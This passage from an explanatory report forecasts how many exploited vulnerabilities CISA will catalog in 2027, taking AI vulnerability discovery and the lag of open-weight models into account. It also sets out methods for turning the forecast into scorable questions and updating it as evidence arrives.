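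Timothée Chauvin, who worked on Epoch AI's review of Mythos Preview, argues that defenders will eventually have the advantage. Before AI, attackers and defenders each searched a small part of the world's code, so they rarely found the same flaws, and attackers could keep using most of theirs. AI lets defenders search nearly everything, which should leave attackers with few flaws that defenders haven't also found.

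A formula shows how this works:

attackers' private flaws = all flaws × share attackers find × (1 − share defenders find and fix)

The shares in this example are invented, and it starts with 1,000 flaws:

| Period | Attackers find | Defenders find and fix | Left for attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 5% | 5% | 48 |
| Both sides adopt AI | 50% | 50% | 250 |
| Defenders search almost everything | 90% | 98% | 18 |

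Attackers end up worse off than they started, but first they go through a period with many more flaws to use. The example assumes that the two sides search independently. If they use similar AI models, they will tend to find the same flaws, and that period will be less dangerous.

Chauvin expects trouble in 2026 and 2027 because patching is slow. Some devices rarely or never receive updates, and AI makes it much easier to turn a published fix into an exploit.

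A test with Firefox supports this concern. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 report in which the Chinese model GLM-5.3 used security fixes that Mozilla had published in its code but not yet sent to users. The model built working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. Every attack needed one click from the victim. Even users who installed every update immediately would have been exposed for a time.

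The strongest objection to the optimistic part of the argument is that finding flaws doesn't fix them. By November, maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* warned that a "discovery boom" could create risks across the whole system if repairs can't keep up. In the formula, a flaw that defenders have found but not fixed still counts as available to attackers, as does one whose patch nobody installs.

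Defenders may also be further from finding all the flaws than Chauvin thinks. He estimates that Mythos Preview and earlier tools found 70% to 80% of the severe flaws in the code they searched, but that requires guessing how many remain undiscovered. Stronger AI models may find kinds of flaws that Mythos Preview missed, and plenty of code hasn't been searched this way.

Garrity was less pessimistic, concluding from data for early 2026 that AI's effect had been "real but modest" and that wider access to advanced models would probably help defenders more than attackers. The data ended in June, before disclosures and CISA's additions rose most steeply.

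Chauvin also expects AI that carries out break-ins to remain a problem after flaws become scarce. Attackers can get in with stolen passwords and use AI for the rest of the attack, so the argument is a limited guide to total harm. The long-run case for defenders is plausible for well-maintained software, but the low patching rate and the Firefox result are stronger evidence that 2027 will be difficult than the formula is that it will be safe.

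### When attackers get comparable AI models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards, which isn't possible with closed models such as GPT-6 Astra. The time open-weight models take to catch up therefore affects how soon ordinary attackers get abilities that mostly defenders and a few companies have now.

On October 16, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. It based this estimate on the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which had the highest score of any open-weight model on Epoch's index of cybersecurity benchmarks.

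The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reached a slightly lower estimate for earlier models. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, still judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

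A single benchmark can hide the gap in hacking ability between models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which requires a complete exploit and not just a crash, GLM-5.3 scored below both.

Adding Epoch AI's estimate to the dates of recent results gives a rough timetable. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench in September 2026, so an open-weight model might match it in March or April 2027. GPT-6 Cyber's result on ExploitGym came in November, so an open-weight model might match that in May or June. A forecast for 2027 should therefore assume that attackers will have such abilities for at least half the year.

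The lag is an average, and some attackers won't have to wait. People can sometimes evade the filters on closed models, and governments may have models of their own. Open-weight models may refuse few hacking requests even before anyone modifies them. In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Axios also reported that researchers had found attackers using open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

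### A worked forecast of exploited flaws in 2027

The question is how many flaws CISA will add to its catalog in 2027. The forecast uses information up to early December 2026 and starts from these inputs:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| CISA additions in 2026 | 360 | 324 by November 27, extended to a full year |
| Share that attackers exploited first | 25% | Assumed; VulnCheck's figure for its own catalog is 23% |
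| CVEs in 2027 compared with 2026 | 1.65 times | Assumes November's pace lasts all year |
| Exploited flaws under the defenders-first model | 0.7 times | Assumed |
| Growth in flaws that attackers find themselves | 1.4 times | Assumed |

At November's pace, there would be about 207,000 CVEs in 2027, compared with roughly 125,000 in 2026. This estimate could be too high if Talos is right that discoveries will peak, or too low if the use of AI to find vulnerabilities keeps growing.

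**The forecast needs a separate term for flaws that attackers find**, because their number doesn't depend on how many flaws defenders disclose. Taking 25% of the 360 flaws gives 90 that attackers found and leaves 270 that became public first. The split is rough because the date of the first known attack doesn't always show who found a flaw first.

**Apply the three models to the other 270.** Their weights are assumed: 40% for constant share, 40% for attacker capacity and 20% for defenders first. Together they give a growth factor of:

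0.4 × 1.65 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 1.2

That corresponds to a b of about 0.36, between VulnCheck's 0.26 and CISA's 0.44. The estimate for flaws that become public first is therefore 270 × 1.2, or 324.

**This step adds the flaws found by attackers.** Google's count of zero-days rose by about 38% in 2026, and better open-weight models should help attackers in 2027, so the forecast multiplies 90 by 1.4 to get 126. This brings the total to 450. The multiplier is uncertain because VulnCheck's data showed no such rise.

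| Model | Weight | Public first | Found by attackers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant share | 40% | 446 | 126 | 572 |
| Attacker capacity | 40% | 270 | 126 | 396 |
| Defenders first | 20% | 189 | 126 | 315 |
| Weighted average | | 324 | 126 | 450 |

**Turning the number into a range.** Even if one of the models is right, errors in the other inputs could make its total wrong. If we also assume that the true number has an 80% chance of falling within a factor of 1.35 of the right model's total, combining the three models gives a median of about 440 and an 80% range of 285 to 675. The chance of more than 400 additions is about 60%, and of more than 600 about 18%.

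**Checking against the past.** The same weights and growth assumptions can be tested on 2026. CISA added 146 flaws in the first half, and the second half is on course to have about 2.6 times as many CVEs as the first. From these figures, the method gives about 223 additions for the second half, while CISA's pace through late November implies about 218. This test is weak because the weights already reflect data from 2026 and the calculation uses the actual growth in CVEs.

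**Find the input that matters most.** Changing one input at a time shows how far each could move the 450:

| Input | Range tried | Resulting forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | Defenders first to constant share | 315 to 572 |
| Yearly pace in 2026 | 292 (first half) to 432 (July to November) | 365 to 540 |
| Growth in CVEs | None to 2.4 times | 380 to 531 |
| Growth in attacker-found flaws | None to 2.5 times | 414 to 549 |
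| Share that attackers exploited first | 15% to 40% | 443 to 461 |

The choice of model affects the forecast most. A week of further work would be most useful for studying how attackers respond to new disclosures, perhaps by checking each flaw published in early 2026 the same number of days after publication. A more exact split between attacker-found and other flaws would barely change the forecast.

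The pace of additions in 2026 is the next largest source of uncertainty, partly because CISA's own listing practice may have changed in June.

### Major incidents in 2027

A forecast could define a major incident as a flaw, or a linked set of flaws, that attackers use to compromise at least 400 organizations during the year. ToolShell would have qualified in 2025. One such incident is too little evidence for a reliable base rate, so the starting point is an assumed rate of one major incident for every 360 flaws in CISA's catalog.

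With 450 flaws, that gives 1.25 incidents. AI could also make each flaw more dangerous, because faster exploits reach more unpatched systems. Allowing for this with an assumed factor of 1.3 raises the expected number to about 1.6. If incidents happen independently, the chance of at least one is:

1 − e^−1.6 ≈ 80%

The true rate could easily be much lower or higher. Suppose there is a 25% chance that it is 0.5 incidents a year, a 50% chance that it is 1.6 and a 25% chance that it is 4. The chance of at least one incident in a year is then 39%, 80% or 98% respectively, and the weighted average is 74%. An 80% range for the number of incidents runs from zero to three.

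This forecast is most sensitive to the base rate, so a forecaster could improve it by listing every incident since 2020 that meets the definition. The extra flaws in CISA's catalog may be in less popular products, in which case the number of major incidents would grow more slowly than the catalog.

Forecasting harm in dollars requires an estimate of the loss from each incident. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) describes how to do this for a single organization. A simulation randomly draws the number of incidents in a year and a loss for each, then adds up the losses. Repeating this thousands of times gives the chance that a year's losses will exceed any given amount. The paper draws losses from a lognormal distribution but notes that this understates the most extreme losses. A forecast for the whole economy would need a separate term for disasters.

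### Making the forecast testable

"Exploitation will rise sharply in 2027" can't be scored, because people could argue afterwards about almost every word. A usable question names a catalog, a period and a date for checking:

1. How many CVEs will have a date in 2027 as their "date added" in CISA's catalog, as of January 15, 2028? Include any that CISA has since removed.
2. Of the CVEs published from January to June 2027, how many will VulnCheck report as exploited within 31 days, as of September 30, 2027?
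3. Will a government agency or an incident response company report by March 31, 2028, that attackers compromised at least 400 organizations in 2027 through one flaw or linked set of flaws?

The forecaster should also decide in advance what to do if CISA changes its listing rules or VulnCheck doesn't publish the figure. Otherwise, they may be tempted to choose whichever substitute makes the forecast look good.

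The Brier score works for yes-or-no questions. A forecast of 60% that CISA will add more than 400 flaws scores 0.16 if it does and 0.36 if it doesn't, and lower is better. For an 80% range, a standard rule is:

score = width of the range + 10 × distance by which the result falls outside it

The range from 285 to 675 has a width of 390. If the result is 700, which is 25 above the range, the score is 390 + 10 × 25, or 640. A range of 400 to 500 would score 100 if the result was 450, but 2,100 if it was 700. Narrow ranges therefore score better overall only if they contain the result often enough.

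One year's result is too little evidence to judge a forecaster. Asking the same questions every quarter, and separately for products such as firewalls and website plugins, would provide more. Scoring a simple alternative, such as "CISA will add 360 flaws again," also helps. If the elaborate forecast doesn't beat that over time, the extra work isn't making it more accurate.

### Early signs

The three models make different predictions for early 2027, so the weights can change well before the year ends. These figures assume that CVEs keep coming at November's pace:

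| Sign | Constant share | Attacker capacity | Defenders first |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA additions, January to March | About 143 | About 99 | About 79 |
| VulnCheck's flaws exploited within 31 days, among CVEs published January to June | About 590 | About 200 | About 140 |

Bayes' rule multiplies each model's old weight by the probability of the result under that model, then scales the products to add up to 100%. If CISA adds 140 flaws by the end of March, and the margin of error is the same as in the yearly forecast, the weight on constant share would rise from 40% to about 73%. Attacker capacity would fall to 25% and defenders first to 2%. Quarterly counts vary more than yearly ones, so a careful forecaster would change the weights somewhat less.

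VulnCheck's count of early exploitation is the better test because the predictions are further apart, every flaw has the same follow-up time, and the count doesn't depend on what CISA decides to list.

Other developments should change particular inputs:

- An open-weight model that matches GPT-6 Astra before March 2027 would justify a higher estimate for attacker-found flaws.
- A sustained fall in zero-days, while disclosures keep rising, would favor the defenders-first model.
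- Verizon's next figures on patching will show whether organizations have become faster than the 43-day median of 2025. If they have, the assumed increase in damage per flaw is probably too high.
- A rise in European reports of exploited flaws may only reflect the new reporting law, so it shouldn't change the weights without support from other counts.

### Common errors

Most bad forecasts in this area come from a few mistakes:

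- **Multiplying candidate findings by 1.4%.** Doing this with the 37,966 candidates from Anthropic's project gives 532 exploited flaws. The percentage applies only to published CVEs, and by November VulnCheck knew of just two exploited flaws credited to Anthropic.
- **Counting attacker-found flaws twice.** VulnCheck's 1.4% already includes them. A forecaster who applies it to all CVEs and then adds a separate term has included the same flaws in both.
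- **Treating a benchmark score as a chance of attack.** Attackers still have to want the target and reach it.
- **Multiplying experts' best guesses.** People tend to give the most likely value. Murray and colleagues noted that combining such values directly is statistically unsound, which is why they drew from each expert's full range.
- **Using the same trend twice.** If the 2026 pace already reflects better AI tools, adding a large AI effect on top may count some of that effect again. The forecast of 450 has this risk, because its starting pace includes the busy months after July.
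- **Changing the question after the result.** If CISA adds only 300 flaws in 2027, a forecaster who expected 450 can't switch to VulnCheck's larger count and declare success.
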